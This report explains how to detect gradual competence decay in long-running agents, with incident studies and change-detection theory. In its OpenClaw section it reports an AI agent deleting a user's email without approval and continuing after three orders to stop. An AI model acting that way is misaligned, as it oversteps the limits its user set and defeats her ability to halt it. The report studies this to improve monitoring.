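# Detecting gradual loss of competence in long-running autonomous agents

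## What competence decay is and how it differs from ordinary error

Competence decay occurs when an autonomous agent becomes less likely to do its next step correctly the longer it runs, even though the task has not become harder. An autonomous agent here means any system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out for long stretches without a person approving each one, such as a robot, a server program, or an AI model that uses software tools. The decline is easy to miss because a decaying agent usually keeps producing output in the normal format.

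After a year of driving round a hospital, a delivery robot may have worn tyres and dust on its range sensor. Each turn of a wheel then carries it slightly less far than its software assumes. A booking server may run for weeks with a bug that stops it from releasing some of the memory each request needed, so responses slow down and eventually requests fail. Engineers call this software ageing, which means that a program fails more often or performs worse the longer it runs without a restart. They treat it with planned restarts, which clear the accumulated faults before they cause a failure. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an AI agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes, picks a supplier, waits perhaps two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and follows it for another three weeks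 until the goods arrive. In the meantime, the supplier may raise the price or never answer.

A language model by itself takes in a text and continues it. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that runs this loop, called the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls that the model writes (a database query, say, or an email to a supplier) and feeds the results back. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), the announcement of a harness for long-running agents, also counts storage as part of the harness. This storage can hold the agent's log, which records its observations, actions and tool results in sequence.

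Context is the text a model uses to choose its next action: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the messages and results so far. Each turn adds to it, and a model accepts only a limited amount. Near the limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary so the agent can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A detail missing from the summary may remain in the log, where a monitor can find it, but it is no longer in the model's context.

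### Errors that compound at constant reliability

An agent can fail most of its long tasks without its competence decaying. Per-step reliability is the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly, given that the earlier steps were correct. Suppose it is 0.99 at every step, and a single error spoils the task. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nearly two runs in three fail, yet the agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Its hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays at 1%.

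*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general rule that an agent with constant per-step reliability *p* has probability *s* of completing a task of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At a reliability of 0.99, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares this length to the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, even if the agent itself does not change.

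If reliability instead falls evenly from 0.99 at the first step to 0.97 at the last, the chance of 100 correct steps drops to about 13%, and the hazard triples over the run. This is decay, but the success rate alone would not reveal it, since an agent with a constant reliability of 0.98 also finishes about 13% of its runs. The two agents differ in when their first errors occur. By step 50, about 64% of the constant agent's runs have failed, compared with 53% of the decaying agent's. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) recommends estimating the hazard separately for successive stretches of the run, because a constant error rate and a rising one both produce a falling survival curve.

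The two cases call for different remedies. Restarting an agent with a constant reliability of 0.99 at step 50 doesn't help, because its chance of error at each step stays at 1%. Handing the work to a person at that point removes no more risk per remaining step than doing so at the start. A shorter task, a better agent, or a check on each step would help. A check that catches half of all errors and allows one retry would raise the agent's chance of success from 37% to about 60%. Both checks and restarts help the decaying agent. If a restart brings its reliability back to 0.99, one restart at step 50 raises its chance of success from 13% to 22%, and a restart every ten steps raises it to 33%. These figures assume that the agent loses nothing in the restart, which is optimistic for an AI agent with weeks of history in its context.

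*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, calls constant reliability "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", with departures on both sides. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports both kinds. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same arithmetic gives 34%. Averaging models of unequal ability accounts for part of that excess. The paper attributes shortfalls like Qwen's to agents persisting in their errors. In the strict model, persistence cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the first error has already failed the task. Either the agent recovers from some errors in short runs and from fewer in long ones, or its hazard rises, or the longer tasks are harder step for step.

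Experiments that score individual steps come closer to separating competence decay from ordinary error. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn falls as a task goes on, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a mean per-step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last. Mittal's agents rarely recovered after a first error, so part of that fall would appear even if the chance of a first error stayed the same at every step, because more runs have already gone wrong by the last third. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each update against the state before it, whether or not that state was correct.

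### Changed systems and harder work

An agent can also get worse because its developer changes it. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep its answers short. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

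Running a fresh copy of the agent on the same work separates most such cases from decay. If the fresh copy does as badly as the old one, running time is not the cause, and the remedy is to reverse the change. This comparison would not have separated the second Claude Code fault from decay. A software update introduced the fault, but it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and from then on it deleted the reasoning behind earlier actions at every turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive in those sessions, while a new session would have worked normally, so users experienced the fault as decay.

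It is more difficult to rule out harder work as the cause of rising errors, because the later steps of a long task are often more demanding than the early ones. Serval gave a small language model a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, and asked it, among other things, to flag any code it had seen before. The hazard of an error on this task rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. But codes that first appeared 150 or 300 records earlier can recur only late in the run, and these repeats are harder to recognise. For repeats 5 or 40 records apart, which occurred throughout, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It did wrongly flag more new codes as repeats, rising from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740, but by then it also had more old codes to confuse them with.

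The same ambiguity affects a dispute over data from METR, a research organisation that plots AI agents' success on tasks against the time people need for them. Ord's half-life paper argued that the data fit well with a constant hazard, or chance of failure, for each minute a person would need. He revised that view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found a falling hazard for every model. Taken at face value, this would mean that agents become more reliable the further they get into a task.

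A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the average hazard fall. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half, and never changes during a run. Its average hazard at the first step is about 2.6%. By step 50, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, more than nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average hazard has dropped below 0.5%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of either shape that METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

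Zhao proposes running every task more than once. If the hazard within tasks is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run of a task twice as long succeeds. If the hazard rises, the success rate of a single run falls to that level before the task length doubles. When Zhao compared runs from different batches in METR's first release of data for individual runs, the results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising hazard. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Even the first result relies on assumptions that the data cannot test, such as an equal mix of difficulty at every task length, and it may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human completion time. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

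### Three routes of decay

True decay in an agent has at least three causes. The first is accumulated context. As the text in front of an AI model grows, the model becomes less able to recall any particular item correctly, and its own earlier mistakes in that text make further mistakes more likely. The second is state drift, in which the world changes while the agent's stored picture of it does not, or the stored picture drifts on its own, as the clock of a missile battery at Dhahran did in 1991. The third is sensor drift, in which wear or fouling slowly changes a sensor's readings although the measured quantity is the same.

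The server's leaked memory belongs with the first route because it builds up inside the system with use. A restart clears memory and context, but it does not clean a lens or correct wrong entries in a file or database. A restarted stock-ordering agent that relies on its old notes will therefore repeat an order at last month's price.

### What a monitor can measure

The most direct signal comes from a person or program comparing what the agent did with what it should have done. For example, they might check whether the parts arrived, the accounts balance, or the robot's position matches a surveyed marker. Such checks can take a lot of work, and the results often arrive only after the harm is done. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever this takes little work, because monitoring final outcomes detects a failing run only after it has failed.

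When the real work can't be checked quickly, an operator can insert a canary test, a task with a known answer that the system performs repeatedly. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, screened 2,336 questions and found about 97% unusable because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 always or never answered them correctly. The model took the remaining 78 daily and got 58.4% right in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error on each change was 1.8 points, so a real loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. This panel tests whether the model on offer has changed, but detecting decay in an agent three weeks into a job requires a canary inside the run. Serval had the model copy a random token at every step, and discarded any run in which it copied fewer than 90% correctly over 20 steps. None of the 212 runs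 in the original study fell below that threshold, although recognition of old codes had worsened in many of them, because a canary tests only the ability it exercises.

Resource and timing measurements do not require known answers. Free memory, response time, context length and the number of retries can be recorded continuously with little overhead. They track conditions under which failure is more likely, but an agent can go wrong while all of them look normal. Another approach compares sources that should agree, such as two sensors measuring the same quantity, or the agent's note of an open order and the supplier's database. A disagreement proves that at least one source is wrong but does not show which one, and two sensors that foul at the same rate will continue to agree as both become less accurate.

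Another source of evidence is patterns in the log, such as an action repeated without effect or a tool call that the harness cannot parse. Mittal found unparseable turns in 21% of runs, and more of them in longer runs. The last source is the agent's own report, which may be a stated confidence, a request for help or the result of a self-check. This report takes almost no effort to collect, but it depends on the same competence that is in doubt. Sinha and colleagues found that instructing models to verify their own answers only partly reduced their tendency to build on earlier mistakes.

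Setting a threshold on any of these signals turns it into an alarm. A false alarm is one raised while the agent is working as well as before. False alarms add up over long runs, so a monitor that errs on 1% of its checks will raise about ten in a healthy run of 1,000 checks. Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of. Tests of monitors often omit both the false alarm rate and the lead time, and instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the monitor scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one (0.5 is chance). A monitor can have a high AUROC even if its score rises only at the last step, when the order has already gone out.

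The lead time needed depends on the response. Handback is the transfer of control from the agent to a person, who has to notice the alarm, work out what the agent has been doing and then act. If nobody takes over in time, the fallback is a safe stop, a state the agent can reach alone and in which it does little harm. The hospital robot can park against a wall, and the stock-ordering agent can stop placing orders and leave a list of those still open. Both stops can still cause problems, since a parked robot may block a corridor and a factory may run out of parts.

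## What incident investigations found

An incident investigation works backwards from a known harm, so it can establish whether a warning signal existed, who had it, and how long before the harm. The evidence is unusually detailed for a Patriot missile battery that failed in 1991 and an Air France jet that crashed in 2009. For two AI agents that went wrong in 2026, the evidence is mainly one user's posts and one company's account of its own product.

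### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time. The resulting error grew with every hour of operation, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

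A Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and then processes signals only from that region, called the range gate. An object that appears in the gate counts as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and dismisses the first detection as false.

To position the gate, the computer needs the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. Its clock counts tenths of a second as whole numbers from start-up, and the software multiplies that count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about one part in a million. The converted time therefore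 falls 0.0034 seconds behind in an hour, and a third of a second behind in 100 hours. GAO calculated how far this moves the gate away from a Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%. The shift reaches 50% after about 20 hours and is five times as large at 100 hours. By these figures, the battery lost the ability to track Scuds more than three days before one arrived.

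The clock's inaccuracy would have mattered less if the software had converted every time in the same way. The position of the gate depends on the time between two radar detections, and if both times have the same proportional error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. According to Saǧlam, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the roughly six places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time with one error from a time with another, which left the drift since start-up in the result. If this account is right, an update meant to make the Patriot more accurate helped to make its errors grow with running time. GAO does not mention the partial update.

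The shifts in the table are calculations, which GAO checked against the program's instructions. Nobody measured the shift at Dhahran. Patriots had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones for fear that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data reached the Project Office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The data showed a 20% shift after eight hours of continuous running.

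That one measurement was enough to set a limit on continuous running time, because a shift that grows in proportion to time and reaches 20% after 8 hours will reach 50% after 20. According to GAO, Army officials never did this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries continuously for eight hours. That assumption matched the Patriot's original purpose of defending Europe against aircraft while moving often and operating for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days.

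The officials wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that meant. It also told them that new software was on its way. Officials later explained that they had thought more detailed guidance unnecessary because they had not expected anyone to run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The tapes with the new software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but Saǧlam notes that they did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

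In the meantime, crews could have removed the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20% and taken up roughly 0.3% of the battery's operating time. Installing new software took the battery out of service for one to two hours. Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning two hours ahead so that the crew could choose a quieter moment. The message of 21 February did not include the number of hours that such a rule needs.

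Another signal appeared on the night of the attack, but only after the missile was in the air. A unit further forward had tracked the Scud as it flew over, so the crew at Dhahran were expecting it, but it did not appear on their own radar screens.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The failure in flight was sudden, but similar, harmless episodes had accumulated across the fleet over several years. The case therefore offers little evidence about competence decay within a single run, but a good deal about how organisations interpret weak signals and how alarms behave when sensors fail.

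*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, begins the chain of events with the A330's three Pitot probes. These tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computers use to calculate airspeed. At high altitude, ice crystals can block the probes even though they are heated, and the measured speed then drops although the aircraft has not slowed.

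Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 cases in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. Nine happened in 2008 and three at the start of 2009. Airbus could not explain the increase. It concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed each time, and kept the failure classified as "major", a category it did not have to report to the European safety regulator, EASA. EASA learned of the recent cases in September 2008, after Air Caraïbes wrote to the French authorities that it was replacing the probes on all its A330s. After reviewing the cases with Airbus, EASA wrote on 30 March 2009 that new probes need not be compulsory, and that it had asked Airbus for a yearly report on the trend.

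Air France crews filed nine reports between May 2008 and March 2009. Safety staff interviewed most of the pilots and heard nothing that suggested an immediate risk, and in autumn 2008 the airline judged that these events did not immediately affect flight safety. It kept pressing Airbus for a solution, and in April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. Because of that decision, it stopped monitoring the problem on 19 May. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones. The new model might not have prevented the blockage. It had performed better in the manufacturer's icing tests, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition at that height.

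Crews also underreported the problem. After the crash, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more episodes that pilots had not reported as airspeed failures, which meant crews had reported nine of at least 15.

The crews' responses to earlier episodes were another warning. BEA examined 13 episodes from five airlines and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to switch off the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and engine thrust. Four crews had not recognised that the problem was unreliable airspeed. Because every aircraft had stayed under control, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators concentrated on the probes. They relied on the procedure to keep aircraft safe if a probe froze, and did not examine why pilots were not using it.

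On flight 447, the autopilot held the aircraft steady in light turbulence until it disconnected, at most a second and a half after the first speed reading began to fall. That was far too little time for anyone to prepare to take over. In some of the earlier episodes, a jump of ten to twenty degrees in the measured air temperature began before the speed readings went wrong. This jump may be a precursor, but its value as an alarm would depend on how early it begins and how often it occurs without a blockage.

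The pilots had little help in finding the cause. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and some automatic protections. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the copilot who was not flying said they had lost the speeds. Neither copilot called for the procedure. The one who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and slowed down. In less than a minute it was entering a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. BEA's simulation of that first minute indicates that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but changed little in pitch or height.

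The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped, although the stall was getting deeper. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. These sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers reject their readings whenever all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings. Flight 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and the stall had pushed the measured speeds below that limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning again.

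The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning first stopped, so the silence may not have changed the outcome. Still, a rule designed to prevent false alarms had switched the alarm off in the most dangerous state the aircraft could be in. People normally take it as good news when an alarm stops, so a monitor that has lost its input should indicate this instead of going silent.

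Earlier false alarms may also have made the warning less effective. It had sounded in nine of the 13 earlier episodes, mostly because turbulence briefly raised the angle of attack while the normal protections were off. Those crews tended to treat it as spurious, and no harm followed. BEA considered such activations likely to damage the credibility of a warning that pilots almost never encounter in training or in service.

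French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus should have acted sooner on the fleet record. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026, found them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). According to the trade publication Airways, the court held that earlier action on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training, could have prevented the crash. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and pointed out that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutors' submissions. BEA, which does not assign blame, had described the icing of probes as "known but misunderstood" at the time.

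### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run around the clock. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting her email. By her account, the summary produced by compaction had left out the instruction to wait.

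Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

The agent had lost a constraint on when to use its email skills, but the skills themselves seemed intact, since it searched for old messages and wrote deletion commands without difficulty. A test of those skills would probably have found nothing wrong, and Yue's own trial had not covered the condition that caused the failure. In a reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial provided little evidence about compaction, however long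 it ran.

If Yue's explanation is right, compaction provided a precise signal before the first deletion. The harness carries out compaction, so it can record exactly when it happens. It could have alerted her then, or required her approval for the next deletion. Whether such an alert would be worth the interruption depends on how often compaction drops a rule. Yue saw no signal until the agent's list of commands appeared, after the harm had begun.

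Yue's explanation may be incomplete. According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote that it remembered the order not to delete anything without approval and had "violated" it. If the instruction was still in its context when it started deleting, compaction was not the cause. But a model generates any account of its past behaviour from its current context, and Yue's complaints may have put the rule back there. A log of the exact context the model received before its first deletion would show whether the instruction was still present.

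The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after later orders to stop. The harness may not have passed those orders to the model while a series of commands was still running, or the model may have received them and carried on. These faults need different fixes, but a stop control that works outside the model would protect against both.

No independent investigator has established how much email Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single news article and describes an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails in an AI-written summary.

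### Claude Code

Three faulty updates caused the decline that Claude Code users noticed in March and April 2026, and one of them made individual sessions get worse as they went on. Anthropic has published the dates of the updates and the reasoning behind each, so readers can see what its tests did and did not cover.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

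On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had found no loss in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a wider range of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. A drop that small is easy to miss without many test questions. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

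The update that made sessions decay dates from 26 March and was meant to save money. At each turn, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that the model does not have to process it again, and clears the cache after a period without activity. A user who returned after more than an hour would therefore have to pay for the model to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the session resumed.

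Because of the bug, each later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness also removed the reasoning for the current task. Besides the forgetfulness and repetition, users noticed odd tool choices. The bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that opened a new session and ran straight through could not trigger the bug. Users triggered it in ordinary work because they left sessions open and came back to them later. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line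 sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had.

Users' complaints were evidence of the bug, but they were hard to interpret because Anthropic had already begun investigating reports of declining quality in early March, before the bug existed. Some users also reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because it kept changing the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the model had to process the text again. A program can count such cache failures without judging the quality of any answer. Breaking that count down by session age might have led engineers to the bug sooner, though Anthropic does not say whether anyone was monitoring it.

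Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the engineers already knew the code was faulty and Anthropic does not report how often the same reviewer objects to sound code. The company also promised to have more of its staff use the public version, and to test changes that might reduce the model's intelligence for longer and release them gradually. None of these measures specifically tests old or resumed sessions, although staff who use the public version for daily work will produce some.

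### How often the same signal is harmless

Investigators look for signals in runs that went wrong, so they can show that a signal existed but not how often it appears in runs that end well. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how often an alarm based on the signal would be false. For example, Yue's posts cannot show how many compactions leave an instruction intact, and Anthropic's account does not give the number of complaints that arrive in a month when nothing is wrong.

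The conversion error at Dhahran was in the software, so by GAO's figures any Patriot battery running that software would have been unable to track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation. An alarm at that point would have been correct, but the fault would have caused no harm unless a Scud came the battery's way. Anyone judging by incidents alone would have seen long runs end safely and might have concluded that long runs were safe.

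Probe icing has no such formula, so the harmless cases have to be counted from records. Airbus's 16 cases and flight 447 make 17 known episodes with one crash, a rate of about 6%. With only one crash in the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 29%. The 6% is probably too high, because crashes are always counted, while Air France's pilots had left at least six harmless episodes unreported.

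## Theory of how soon a slow decline can be detected

An operator who sets an alarm on any signal has to trade false alarms against delay, because a lower threshold catches a decline sooner but also raises more alarms on healthy agents. Statisticians study this trade-off as sequential change detection, in which observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and a procedure must raise an alarm soon after the change but seldom before it. The theory puts a lower limit on the delay, which depends on how much information each observation gives about the change and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

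### The CUSUM procedure

E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, published in 1954, keeps a running score of the evidence for a decline. Suppose a healthy agent passes 80% of its canary tests, and its operator wants to know whether the rate has dropped to 77%. Each result adds its log-likelihood ratio to the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability after the decline to its probability before. A failure adds ln(0.23/0.20), or 0.1398, and a pass adds ln(0.77/0.80), or −0.0382.

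While the agent is healthy, passes outnumber failures four to one and the score tends to fall. If it could fall without limit, months of good results would push it far below zero, and later failures would first have to bring it back up. Page's procedure therefore resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. After the decline the score tends to rise, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *h*.

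After the decline, the score rises by an average of *D* per test. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly a typical result from the declined agent favours "declined" over "healthy". In the example, *D* is 0.77 × (−0.0382) + 0.23 × 0.1398, or about 0.0027. The score therefore needs about *h*/*D* tests to reach the threshold *h*. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of *h* with simulated data whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. A threshold of 2 triggered the alarm 60 observations after the shift, while a threshold of 1 triggered a false alarm at observation 112.

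Setting *h* to the natural logarithm of *N* guarantees an average of at least *N* observations before a false alarm. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 canary tests, *h* is about 9.2. Detecting the fall to 77% then takes about 9.2/0.0027, or 3,400 tests, which is 34 days at 100 tests a day. For a fall to 50%, *D* is 0.223 and detection takes about 41 tests, less than half a day. A three-point fall is about the size of the drop Anthropic eventually measured after instructing Claude Code to keep its answers short.

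Replacing CUSUM with another procedure would not help much. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) compared procedures with the same average time to a false alarm by their worst-case expected delay. He proved that as false alarms become rarer, the ratio of the shortest possible delay to ln(*N*)/*D* approaches 1, and that the same holds for CUSUM's delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, the proof treats change detection as a set of one-sided hypothesis tests. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) credits Moustakides with showing in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion at any false alarm rate.

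The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it overstates the delay considerably for small declines. With a threshold of 9.2, the CUSUM for a fall to 77% would raise a false alarm about once in four million tests, far less often than the average of one per 10,000 that the operator asked for. An operator who knows the healthy pass rate can lower the threshold until false alarms match that average. The table compares the delays from the formula with those from the tuned threshold, using a standard random-walk approximation for the latter.

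| Pass rate falls from 80% to | Tests to detect, *h* = 9.2 | Tests to detect, tuned threshold | Extra failures before the tuned alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3,400 | 900 | 27 |
| 70% | 330 | 160 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 30 | 9 |

Tuning cuts the delay for the three-point fall from 34 days to nine. Since CUSUM is exactly optimal, nine days is close to the limit for anyone who sees only 100 independent test results a day. For small declines, *D* grows roughly with the square of the fall, so halving the fall makes detection take about four times as long by the simple formula. The last column of the table shows that smaller declines cause more failures before anyone can detect them.

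Easier canaries can shorten the delay because their results vary less. If the agent normally passes 99% of them, the simple formula gives about 355 tests to detect a fall to 96%, compared with 3,400 for a fall from 80% to 77%. The gain disappears if the agent still passes easy canaries as often as before, which may happen early in a decline.

A drop in per-step reliability from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts success on 100-step tasks by nearly two thirds. Detecting that drop takes about 2,350 checked steps by the simple formula, and several hundred even with a tuned threshold. No monitor that learns only whether each step was correct can reliably detect such a decline within one 100-step run. An operator can pool results from many agents of the same age to detect that agents tend to decay at that age, but the pooled results do not show which agents have decayed.

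Tuning also relies on an accurate baseline. A pass rate of 80% estimated from 1,000 tests has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the true healthy rate is one standard error lower, at 78.7%, the tuned CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 2,500 tests instead of every 10,000.

### When the decline is a slope

Wear and accumulated context usually reduce competence gradually, so the evidence is weakest at the start. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to changes that develop over time. The expected delay is roughly the time it takes for the summed divergence of successive observations to reach the alarm threshold *h*.

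Suppose the canary pass rate starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point every ten days, with 100 tests run each day. The divergence per test grows with the square of the fall, so the total divergence grows with the cube of time. The total reaches the alarm threshold of 9.2 after about 45 days, when the pass rate is about 75.5%. A sudden fall to 75.5% would have taken about 15 days to detect. A linear decline always takes about three times as long to detect as a sudden fall to the pass rate at which the alarm sounds.

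If the slope is ten times gentler, the alarm comes after about 207 days, when the agent has lost only two points. That is a smaller loss than on the steeper slope, but more than 200 extra tests have failed by then, compared with about 100. These figures use the simple threshold, so a tuned threshold would shorten the delays.

They also assume that the procedure knows the shape of the decline. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* tested five monitoring charts on drifting processes, and the one designed for a linear trend performed best overall when false alarms were rare. Liang and colleagues also point out that if the agent's gradual recovery is fast enough, the evidence may never reach the threshold and the decline may escape detection.

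Updating the baseline can hide a slow decline. On the gentler slope, an operator who recalculates the healthy pass rate every month compares the agent with a standard only about 0.3 points above its current pass rate, too small a difference to notice. A fixed baseline from the start of the deployment avoids this, provided that the canary tests stay the same.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

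A more familiar approach is to compare the recent pass rate with the old one in an ordinary significance test. At the 5% level, this test gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy systems if the operator runs it once, on a number of results fixed in advance. But a monitor repeats the test as new results arrive, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks, and to 100% with unlimited checks.

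In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed how repeated checking causes errors, using simulated results from a process that never changed. An ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they checked it once. When they checked it after each new result, the share of simulations with at least one error soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restored the guarantee but made the test much less sensitive, because this correction doesn't account for how strongly successive checks are correlated.

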